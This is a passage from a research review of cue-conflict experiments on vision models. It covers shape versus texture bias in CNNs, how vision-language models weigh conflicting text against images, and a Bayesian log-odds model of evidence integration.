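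REFINED-BIAS also removes a contradiction in the literature. On the old benchmark, the more accurate models followed texture more when researchers varied only the training of a ResNet-50, but followed shape more when researchers varied the architecture and kept the training fixed. On REFINED-BIAS, the more accurate models follow shape more in both comparisons.

However, REFINED-BIAS is no longer really a conflict test. The average CNN ranked the right category first for 46% of the shape cues and 63% of the texture cues. The two figures add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if both cues were in the same image. The test compares two single-cue baselines, and a model could recognize both cues equally well and still follow texture whenever they disagree. Kim and colleagues also validate the test partly by checking that it gives the results they expect, such as no change in preference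 after adversarial training (training on images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes). That is weak evidence if the expectation might be wrong. Their sensitivity scores are a real improvement, but they should be reported alongside a conflict result rather than in place of one.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used images without cue conflict. They took 800 ordinary photos from the same 16 categories, weakened one feature at a time, and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photo into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the shape of an object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed color by converting the photos to grayscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The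 table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. In their tests, ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture but 72% when local shape was disrupted. Modern training reduced the loss from disrupted shape to 38%. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, came close to people on every measure.

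This contradicts the original result less than the title suggests. Suppose a simple classifier adds up evidence, with 3 points from texture and 2 from shape, and picks the category with the most points. On an ordinary photo of a cat, "cat" gets all 5. Without the texture, "cat" still wins with 2 points, so the classifier loses no accuracy. But on a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2 every time. This classifier has a shape bias of zero, yet it doesn't need texture. A conflict test shows which cue a model follows but not whether the model needs that cue, which suppression measures. Burgert and colleagues do refute a common reading of the original result, that CNNs can't recognize much without texture.

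Their claim that CNNs rely more on shape than on texture is harder to defend, because they compared a strong intervention with a mild one. By their own measures of image content, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges between tiles.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fair. They describe each image with a fixed set of simple features and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

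SDI = 1 − J(suppressed images) / J(clean images)

If blurring lowers J from 2 to 1.5, for example, the SDI is 0.25. They then compared blur, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at equal SDI. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. That would mean the CNNs depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

It isn't clear that the matching produced the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the tile shuffling with warping and used a different texture filter. Before any matching, at one fixed setting of each, four of the five CNNs already kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under blur and 72% under warping. Blur also weakens fine edges, which are part of an object's shape. So the ranking of shape and texture depends heavily on how the experimenter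 removes them, and neither team has shown which one CNNs rely on more in general.

The suppression method has the advantage of working on images where mixing a shape with a texture would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images and on medical images. The networks trained on aerial views depended much more on texture, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. Most of those trained on medical images depended strongly on color. Like the results with Stylized-ImageNet, this suggests that networks use whichever cues are useful in their training data.

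### Following shape without recognizing it well

A model can get a high shape bias by becoming bad at textures, so researchers also need a test that measures only shape recognition. Doshi and colleagues built one from visual anagrams. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a model can't tell them apart by local texture. A model scores only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing succeeds on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

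Networks that process only small patches scored between 1 and 6% on the anagrams, which suggests that a model can't succeed by using only the seams between tiles. Two vision transformers, networks that can compare distant parts of an image directly, had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but one scored 24% on the anagrams and the other, which was trained on pictures with text, scored 78%. Training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across the 86 networks, the anagram score predicted resistance to image noise better (correlation of 0.81) than shape bias did (0.62).

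This weakens the case for treating shape bias as a goal. It also means the conclusion of *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* about more global representations needs support from a test of this kind, because weaker texture recognition alone could cause a shift on conflict images.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a network to rely on shape by copying human development. Newborns see blurry images with little contrast or color, and their vision improves over years. The team used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to schedule how the training images changed, so that the network started with a newborn's view and ended with an adult's. All the tests used sharp images.

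An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photos had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the developmental schedule raised these to 70% and 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a third reached 90%, which is in the range of human scores. Most of the gain came from contrast. Changing only contrast over time gave a shape bias of 73%, while changing only blur gave 41%. Faint patterns are mostly texture, and low contrast sensitivity removes them while leaving the strong outlines. The same stages in random order worked less well.

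Lu and colleagues have some evidence that the schedule, which hides texture early in training, does not raise the score in the same way as training on stylized images. They tested networks on scenes whose parts form a hidden shape and recorded how often each network named that shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 named it in 9% of images, one trained on stylized images in 14%, and the developmental network with the strongest shape bias in 36%. The developmental network that kept the best accuracy named it in only 16%, so much of its gain on the conflict images did not carry over to hidden shapes.

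### Vision-language models and prompts

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the conflict images to VLMs released in 2023 and 2024. Each model chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. Most had a shape bias between 53 and 74%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. GPT-4V had the lowest, at 48%. It also refused to answer about 10% of the time, which lowers its accuracy but doesn't affect its shape bias. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

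The researchers report every shape bias together with accuracy, which is the share of answers that match either cue. When they asked for short captions instead of a letter, average shape bias barely changed, from 61.6 to 63.9%, but accuracy fell from 78.9 to 71.0% because many captions were too vague to name a category.

Many of these VLMs get their visual information from CLIP, which alone has a shape bias of about 60%. Adding a language model changed the shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 points, so a VLM doesn't simply inherit the bias of its vision component. The language model also seems to discard one of the cues. In three models that could be examined, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of images.

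To see whether prompts could change the shape bias, Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture". They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, with the scores as feedback. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49 to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. Prompts that asked for texture changed the bias more than prompts that asked for shape, which often gave about the same result as neutral ones. The search used the same images as the final test, so the range shows that effective prompts exist, but not that they would work as well on new images.

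Asking for the texture changes which answer is correct, so the result doesn't necessarily show that language changes how the model sees. A shape bias of 49% is a preference when the question is neutral, but when the question asks for the texture, it means that the model got about half of its recognizable answers wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can follow an instruction to use one cue and ignore another. People aren't good at this either. According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the people whom Geirhos's team had told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%, although the illegible textures may have contributed.

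### Rules for stimuli and scores

The dispute over shape and texture has produced some practical rules, and most of them also apply when the conflicting cues come from separate channels, such as an image and a caption.

- Check that both people and models can read each cue after mixing. Geirhos and colleagues checked the source images, but a cue that is clear in the source can disappear in the mixture. One way to test a shape is to give it a meaningless texture with the same algorithm, as in Stylized-ImageNet, and ask what it is.
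- Vary the strength and area of each cue. If the winner changes when the background is blank, the result should say so.
- Report the shares of answers that match each cue and neither cue, out of all trials, and count refusals separately. A ratio is only a summary of these. Results for each category are worth reporting too, since *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture varies strongly from one kind of object to another.
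- Let the model choose from all the answers it would normally have, or show how much the score changes when the list is shorter.
- Don't infer from a conflict result that a model needs the winning cue. That takes a suppression test, preferably with several ways of removing each cue, because the choice of method can reverse the ranking.
- Before claiming that training has improved a model's use of a cue, test that cue where the other one can't help, as the anagrams do for shape.

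## Text against image in vision-language models

Cue conflicts are easy to produce with text, because one sentence can contradict a photograph by naming a different color or number, with no need to edit the image. Researchers have built thousands of conflicts this way. Controlling them is harder, because which source a VLM follows also depends on how confident the text sounds, the instructions that usually accompany it, and whether it comes before or after the image.

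### How to build a conflict item

Suppose a photo shows a red kettle on a stove, and an existing dataset asks, "Is the kettle red?" Researchers usually have a language model turn such an example into a conflict item. The prompt in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) asks for roughly these steps:

1. Rewrite the question so that a word or short phrase answers it, with no list of options and no yes or no: "What color is the kettle?"
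2. State the answer that the image supports: "red".
3. Invent a passage of one or two sentences that supports a different answer: "A blue kettle stands on the stove."

The passage should contradict the image only on the point being tested. If it described a different scene, such as a bathroom, the model could reasonably treat it as belonging to another picture.

Each source also needs to be tested on its own. In *Words or Vision*, GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description of each image, and the researchers gave three models only the descriptions. On questions about photos, the models answered correctly 84 to 90% of the time from the true descriptions and 16 to 19% from the false ones, so the false text misled them. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) keeps only questions that the models answered correctly before seeing any misleading text.

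For their benchmark MC², described in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept only items that weak VLMs could answer from the picture alone and also from the passage alone. Three people then checked each remaining item. All the models they tested scored above 95% when given either source alone. The filter leaves only easy items, so MC² measures what models do when both sources are clear.

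The last decision is how to score answers that match neither source. *Words or Vision* compares the answer to a conflict item with the model's own image-only and text-only answers and puts everything else under "other". MC² offers two options, asks each question twice with the options in swapped order, and discards the item if the model changes its answer. A free-form reply such as "The text says blue, but the kettle in the picture is red" needs a separate category. Otherwise it will probably count as following the picture, although the model also pointed out the conflict, which is more useful.

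### How often the text wins

*Words or Vision* introduced the phrase "blind faith in text". The team tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions, pairing each question with a matching, a false and an irrelevant passage. The table shows results for four of the models when the passage was false. The text share is the percentage of answers that match the text, out of those that match either the text or the image.

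| Model | Accuracy on photos, no passage | Accuracy on photos, false passage | Text share, photos | Text share, math problems | Text share, website brands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% | 29% | 1% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B fits the description "blind faith" in text well, but Claude Sonnet does not. How often a model follows the text depends about as much on the task as on the model. Qwen2-VL-7B mostly followed the text on math problems with figures, but almost never did when identifying a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

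Qwen2-VL-7B also shows that text share can understate the effect of false text. On photos, its text share was only 29%, but the false passages lowered its accuracy by 35 points. Many of its answers probably matched neither the passage nor the photo, and text share excludes those answers, as the shape-bias formula does.

A small amount of fine-tuning can change these preferences. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples raised its accuracy with false passages from 29% to 71%, but lowered its accuracy with matching ones from 92% to 88%. The examples mixed plain text, ordinary image questions, and image questions with matching, false or irrelevant passages.

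Zhang and colleagues tested 20 VLMs on MC², which has 2,000 items covering eight tasks, and found that most leaned toward the text. In their most extreme example, LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image on 13% of the items where it chose consistently. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned slightly toward the image, and within each model family the larger versions followed the image more. Across ten models, the preference for images had a 0.96 correlation with average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks of visual understanding. One explanation is that models with better visual understanding follow the image more, even though all of them could answer these questions from the image.

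Pan and colleagues, who also drew on MC² items, report the opposite preference for two of the same model families. By MC²'s ratio, their Qwen2.5 model followed the image 37% of the time and their InternVL3 model 35%. Their models were also less accurate on each source alone, at 82 to 88%. The two studies may differ in model size, answer format and prompt, and it isn't clear which of these reversed the result. A claim such as "Qwen2.5-VL prefers images" is therefore unsafe unless it specifies the protocol.

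Pan and colleagues also blurred the images in three steps and tested Qwen3 at each.

| | Original | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct from the image alone | 85% | 84% | 77% | 65% |
| Conflict: matches the image | 47% | 40% | 14% | 3% |
| Conflict: matches the text | 42% | 49% | 74% | 85% |

Qwen3 relies less on the image as it gets blurrier, as the reliability rule predicts, but this reliance falls much more steeply than its accuracy. At the strongest blur, Qwen3 could still answer 65% of the questions from the image, yet it followed at most one in twenty of those images when the text disagreed. Accuracy is a crude measure of a source's strength because a model can answer correctly while being barely more confident in that answer than in the alternative. Telling whether Qwen3 undervalues blurred images or just finds them weak evidence requires the probabilities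 behind its answers.

### Followed the text, or just thrown off?

If a false passage lowers accuracy, the model may have adopted the passage's answer, or the extra text may have disrupted it in some other way. *MC-CXR* (2026) separates these possibilities with chest X-rays. Across ten VLMs, when misleading text made a model abandon a correct answer, the new answer matched the misleading label in 713 of 956 cases (75%). When misleading visual context did so, the new answer matched in only 78 of 443 cases (18%). A drop in accuracy alone would not show that the text usually determined the new answer while the visual context usually did not.

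Geolocation gives a finer measure, because a wrong guess has a distance and a direction. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 20 recent VLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, identify where a photo was taken. The text is on signs inside the photo, so both cues reach the model through the image. An image editor produced four variants of each of 5,111 scenes. It removed the chosen text in one and, in the other three, replaced it with text that suited the location, unrelated text, and text that pointed somewhere else.

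Compared with the blank signs, suitable text reduced the average error by 379 km. Text pointing elsewhere increased it by 1,577 km, but unrelated text also increased it by 959 km. The unrelated signs suggest that a large part of the 1,577 km could come from something less specific than models acting on the location in the text, which a test of conflicting signs alone would not show. However, the unrelated signs may also mislead models about location, because text in the wrong language can hint at a region without naming a place.

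The models also followed the false sign to some extent. On average, every model's guesses moved closer to the place named on the sign, and 6.5 to 20.1% of guesses, depending on the model, landed within 50 km of it.

### Order and instructions

*Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the order of the image and the passage in a prompt matters. Each prompt began with the instructions and ended with the question, and only the order of the image and the passage between them changed. The instructions said to answer from the image and mentioned that a description was also present. Three VLMs answered questions about 240 images from each of two datasets, with the answer options in both orders. The table shows how often they chose the answer that matched the image when the passage was false.

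| Model | GQA, image first | GQA, image last | VQAv2, image first | VQAv2, image last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28% | 45% | 70% | 85% |
| Idefics3-8B | 41% | 68% | 67% | 95% |
| Pixtral-12B | 24% | 36% | 62% | 76% |

Putting the image last raised the rate at which models followed it by 12 to 28 points. On GQA, Idefics3 would count as a text-follower with the image first and an image-follower with the image last. The order made little difference when the passage was unrelated to the question (−2 to +3 points), so the effect depends on the conflict. When Li and colleagues removed the image and varied the order of a true and a false passage, moving the true passage to the end changed accuracy by −11 to +56 points, so a simple preference for whatever comes last doesn't explain the effect.

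*Words or Vision* had reported the reverse for the model Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues traced this to the prompt's layout. *Words or Vision* had put the passage in one block with the task instructions and a warning that the text might be wrong, then swapped the whole block with the image. Moving the image to the end therefore also moved the instructions and the warning to the beginning.

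A repeat of the test used Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 807 questions that the model answered correctly from each source alone. With the original layout, moving the image last lowered the rate at which the model followed the image by 28.6 points. When the same instructions and warning stayed in front of both sources, moving the image last raised that rate by 9.5 points. The correction is convincing because the two tests differed only in whether the instructions moved. Future studies should run both orders and report the average along with the difference.

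Telling a model which source to use has had mixed results. In *Words or Vision*, changing "focus on the text" to "focus on the image" lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average text share only from 16.8 to 14.2%. On MC², an instruction to use the image raised the same model's image answers from 15 to 32%, still a minority. Li and colleagues found that an explicit rule to prioritize the image in a conflict didn't remove the order effect.

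Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, show that some VLMs can tell whether information came from the image or the text. They paired images with captions describing entirely different scenes, then asked what was in the image or what was in the caption. The best of 11 VLMs almost always reported the right source, averaged over both orders. The sources are easier to keep apart in this setup than when they give two colors for the same kettle. Still, confusion about the source doesn't explain why a model follows the text if it can report either source on request.

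### Does the model notice the conflict?

A following rate doesn't show whether the model compared the two sources and picked one, or never detected that they disagreed. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested this with 500 questions about images. They paired each image with a false description, as usual, but also built two controls. One paired the false description with a true one, and the other paired the original image with an image generated to match the false description. GPT-4o judged whether each model's free-form answer mentioned a conflict.

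Models mentioned conflicts between two texts or two images up to about 90% of the time, but as little as 3% of the time when the conflict was between text and an image. The image-image control rules out the explanation that the models saw too poorly to notice. Asking the models to report any conflict helped, as did asking directly whether the sources would give the same answer, but the gap remained.

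Stronger models have since done much better. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) changed one object or attribute in each of 1,289 captions and gave models four options, including "Conflicting information – cannot answer". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option 88% of the time and GPT-5 87%. The smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose it 14% and 8% of the time, and most open models were close to zero. When GPT-5 missed a conflict, it nearly always gave the text's answer.

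Offering a conflict option reveals that a conflict is possible, so these rates may overstate how often a model would raise the problem unprompted. The rates also come only from items that contain a contradiction, so a model that always picked the conflict option would score 100%. InstructBLIP, an old and fairly weak model, scored 64%, which seems more likely to reflect a bias toward that option than skill. A test of detection also needs items without a contradiction, to count false alarms.

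A model may act on a false description even when it recognizes that the description is false. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each without writing out any reasoning. The tasks included finding defects in manufactured parts and judging whether a robot had succeeded. Adding a false description turned an average of 19% of correct decisions into errors across eight decision models, and 33% across five general-purpose VLMs.

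The team then asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether the false descriptions in 456 of the items matched the image. The decision models rejected 86% of the descriptions. Yet when the description was present during the task, they made errors 26.4% of the time, and 21.5% of the time on items where they had rejected it. The rejection rate may be somewhat inflated, since "no" was always the right answer, and some of the errors might have occurred without any description. But the yes-or-no answers are still informative, because the error rate was 55% on items where the models had accepted the description. Telling the models to give the image priority lowered the overall error rate to 20.0%, with almost all of the improvement on items where they had rejected the description. The instruction seems to help models act on what they have read correctly in the image, but to do little when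 they have misread it.

### The image against what the model already knows

An image can also conflict with a model's prior knowledge, without a text passage. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) collected pictures of objects with a typical color, such as strawberries, on white backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to outline each object, then shifted its hue while preserving texture and shading. This produced 575 realistic images, such as one of a blue strawberry. They made another 877 images that reversed the relative sizes of two objects, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry.

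Researchers showed three vision-language models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked two kinds of question. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue, and a model could get it wrong by relying on its prior knowledge that strawberries are red. When the question is "What color are most strawberries?", the correct answer is red, and the picture could mislead the model into answering blue.

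| Model | "This", normal color | "This", changed color | "Most", normal color | "Most", changed color |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85% | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro | 87% | 83% | 85% | 43% |

The prior lowered the models' scores by at most about 4 points on "this" questions, while the picture lowered them by 40 to 46 points on "most" questions. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that pictures easily draw models away from their prior knowledge. That describes the answers fairly, but the models may also have misinterpreted the question. Most questions that come with a picture are about the picture, so a model trained on them could interpret "most strawberries" as most of the strawberries in the picture.

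In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar varied the conflict in steps. They recolored objects in ordinary photographs, making a banana purple, for example. They then drained the color from the whole photo in six steps and replaced the object with noise in a seventh. At each step they asked six VLMs either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" The picture is the same for both questions, so any difference in the answers comes from the word "banana".

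On photos with their full color, the models reported the color shown 64 to 79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09, a statistically clear effect in five of the six models. At the intermediate steps of fading, the drop was 0.02 to 0.09. The models were also less likely to report the shown color on faded photos, so the drop grew as a share of the probability without the name. In five models, that share rose from 6–12% to 10–36% at the fourth step. This fits the idea that a prior matters more when the evidence is weak, but Xie and Alanwar couldn't test this idea against an exact Bayesian prediction because the one they built failed a calibration check.

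The figure of 0.04 to 0.09 probably understates the prior's influence. A model can recognize a purple banana without reading the word, so its prior may already affect the answer to the "object" question. Naming an object also seems to help in general. For objects with no typical color, it raised the probability of reporting the shown color by 0.00 to 0.09, perhaps because the name makes clear which thing in the box the question is about. The word "banana" would have to cancel this benefit before it could lower the score.

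Text can also support the model's prior and contradict the image. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, used 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense and added a false sentence supporting the commonsense answer. Without the sentence, GPT-5.1 gave the picture's answer 26.3% of the time, and the six models in the study ranged from 8.6 to 56.3%. Adding the sentence lowered GPT-5.1's score to 7.9%, so most of its failures would have happened without the false text.

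The comparison with the image-only scores is also uneven. The other five models scored higher with the false sentence than without it, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 9% to 52%. Only the prompt with the false sentence told the models to prioritize the image, and that instruction is a more plausible reason for the improvement than the false text itself.

The wording of the false text mattered even more. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with false sentences written by Gemini 3 Flash, but 68.0% when Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the pictures. Those 100 items may be somewhat easier, since GPT-5.1 correctly described 61% of the pictures before it saw any added text, compared with 50% of the full set. That accounts for only a small part of the 60-point difference. Many conflict benchmarks use one language model to write all their passages, so their following rates may depend heavily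 on that model's style. Repeating a sample of the items with a second writer would test this with little extra work.

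## Separating strong evidence from a biased weight

When Pan and colleagues blurred images, Qwen3 mostly followed the conflicting text, even though it could still answer most of the questions from the images alone. The blurred images may have been weak evidence, or Qwen3 may give images less weight than equally strong text. A following rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measures how often the model chose each answer.

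A model may follow false text over an image because the image is weak evidence or because the model underweights images. A sharper picture would help in the first case, but a model that underweights images will sometimes follow false text even when the picture is as clear as the text. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to measure how strongly the image and the text each support their answer alone, then compare that with how the model responds when given both. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman did this in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*.

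### The additive log-odds model

Suppose a picture shows a red kettle and a passage says the kettle is blue. A VLM gives each answer a probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of P(blue)/P(red). Zero means the two answers are equally probable, and positive values favor the text's answer. At log-odds of +2, blue is about 7.4 times as probable as red.

Let T be the passage and V the image. By Bayes' rule,

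P(blue | T, V) / P(red | T, V) = [P(T, V | blue) / P(T, V | red)] × [P(blue) / P(red)]

The left bracket compares how well the passage and image together fit each answer. The right bracket is the prior odds, the model's preference before it gets either source.

Barua and colleagues assume that the model treats the passage and the image as independent once the answer is fixed, so that P(T, V | blue) = P(T | blue) × P(V | blue). A model would violate this if, for example, it took the passage for a caption by someone who had misread the same blurry photo. With independence, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

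s = eₜ + eᵥ + π

Here, s is the log-odds with both sources present, π is the prior log-odds, and eₜ = log[P(T | blue) / P(T | red)] is the evidence strength of the text. The image's evidence strength eᵥ has the same form.

An experimenter can calculate eₜ, which isn't directly observable, from two measurements. The model's log-odds are sₜ = eₜ + π when it gets only the passage and π when it gets neither source, so eₜ = sₜ − π. The image's evidence can be calculated the same way from sᵥ, the log-odds with only the image. With both sources, the log-odds should then be s = sₜ + sᵥ − π, which has no free parameters.

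Real models may count one channel more than the other, so a further assumption gives each channel its own weight:

s = βₜeₜ + βᵥeᵥ + π

The evidence strengths vary from item to item, but the weights are the same for a whole dataset. The ratio βₜ/βᵥ is the integration bias, and a value above 1 means that text counts for more than an equally strong image. In the formula for human size estimates, reliability sets the weights. Here, the evidence strength already includes reliability, because a blurry image moves the log-odds less, so an ideal observer would have both weights equal to 1.

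The table applies the rule to three invented cases with no prior preference.

| Case | Text evidence | Image evidence | Text weight | Image weight | Combined log-odds | Probability of the text's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | +4 | −2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Model B | +2 | −2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Model A, blurred image | +4 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +1.9 | 87% |

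For Model A, the text contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the image contributes 1.0 × (−2) = −2, so the model follows the text even though it gives images more weight. Model B also follows the text, but it gets equally strong evidence from both inputs and gives text more weight.

The last row shows how a result like Qwen3's can arise. With evidence of −0.5, the blurred image alone still makes red the more probable answer, at 62%, so the model would count as able to read it in an accuracy test. When the text conflicts with the image, the text easily outweighs it. A model with no bias against images can thus follow them much less often as blur increases, even while its accuracy falls gradually. Qwen3's accuracy figures can't rule out such a bias, however.

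### Measuring the evidence

Barua and colleagues tested four open-weight VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) on 2,765 conflict items, made up of 1,000 scanned documents, 1,000 everyday photographs and 765 real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of each passage's words with random ones. They combined every blur level with every replacement level, which gave 36 versions of each item. The scans had about 15 times as many pixels as the photographs, so the team resized all the images to a similar number of pixels.

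The experimenters supplied the text's answer and the image's answer and measured the probability the model assigned to each, rather than having it write its own answer. They averaged over tokens so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. This method can go wrong when a model would almost never write either answer in the form supplied. Gemma3, for example, tends to start its answers with a capital letter, and in a check on 90 items the typical combined probability of the two lowercase candidates was about 3 in 100 million. Starting its reply with "The answer is" raised that probability to about 0.6.

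Damaging the passage moved all four models toward the image's answer, and blurring the image moved them toward the text's. How much damage or blur this took depended on the material. On documents, the mildest blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5 from the image to the text, probably because it makes small print unreadable.

### Testing the rule on new combinations

For each model and dataset, the team fitted the weights on the 11 versions with at most one damaged source. They then predicted the log-odds for new items in the 25 versions with both sources damaged. The table shows R², the share of the variation in log-odds that each rule explained, averaged over the three datasets.

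| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use only the more confident channel | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Same, plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Same, plus a free prior weight and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

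The additive rule with two fitted weights did about as well as the more complicated ones. Adding an interaction term, which lets the passage's influence depend on how strongly the image favors an answer, raised R² by at most 0.001. Independence implies no such dependence, but an effect this small is surprising for networks that mix image and text tokens at every layer. Letting the prior's weight vary noticeably improved the fit only for Qwen3.5, whose prior counted for about half to two thirds as much as Bayes' rule requires.

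If the weights are a property of the model, they should also predict its results under other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues tested this by blacking out random pixels and rewriting the passages so that they stayed fluent but supported the answer less and less. For example, one passage named a skier's brand as Rossignol, a later version mentioned only well-known French winter sports gear, and the last described the slope. Weights fitted on blur and word noise predicted the new results almost as well as weights fitted on the new damage, with R² values within 0.021 of each other. The integration bias changed by less than 10% for every model and dataset, including three larger models. This is the study's best evidence that the weights don't just reflect one way of damaging the inputs.

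### Why the text usually won

The evidence ratio is the average strength of the text's evidence divided by that of the image's, on undamaged inputs. Multiplying it by the integration bias shows which channel contributes more to the combined log-odds. The table gives evidence ratio × integration bias, with products calculated before rounding.

| Model | Documents | Photographs | Real-world scenes |
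| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.36 × 1.06 = 1.45 | 1.40 × 1.45 = 2.03 | 2.66 × 1.44 = 3.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 × 0.66 = 0.95 | 2.03 × 0.56 = 1.14 | 2.88 × 0.68 = 1.94 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.58 × 0.96 = 1.52 | 1.41 × 1.04 = 1.47 | 3.77 × 1.27 = 4.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.86 × 0.65 = 1.21 | 2.83 × 0.62 = 1.75 | 3.07 × 0.56 = 1.71 |

The text was stronger evidence than the image for every model on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave images more weight throughout, yet the text still contributed more in five of their six cases. A model that favors images can therefore appear to have what *Words or Vision* calls "blind faith in text". Qwen3.5 leaned toward the image on documents and toward the text on real-world scenes because its evidence ratio doubled from documents to scenes, while its bias stayed nearly the same.

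The evidence ratios are high partly because researchers make items in which the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to find the other answer in a picture. Misread pictures also lower the average. Given only the undamaged image, the models favored the intended answer on 69 to 91% of items, compared with 92 to 96% for the passage alone. So weak image evidence can come from an unclear picture, poor vision, or a wrong label in the dataset.

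The smaller integration biases are less certain than they appear in the table. When Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to averages instead of individual items, the bias on real-world scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 1.27 to 0.95 for Gemma3. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a bias of about 1 on all three datasets. Only the bias of Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V toward images is clear under both methods.

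Every prompt also put the image before the passage, and Li and colleagues found that models follow the image more when it comes last. Some of the fitted bias may therefore come from this order. Repeating the measurements with the order reversed would show how much.

Barua and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They fitted the weights to behavior, and the theory doesn't predict what a given model's weights should be. They varied the evidence but not the prior, so they didn't test conflicts with existing knowledge, such as a purple banana. Their log-odds only approximate what a model would write. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choice matched the sign of the log-odds 75 to 82% of the time, counting only cases where swapping the order of the options didn't change the choice.

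### The same model on other VLMs

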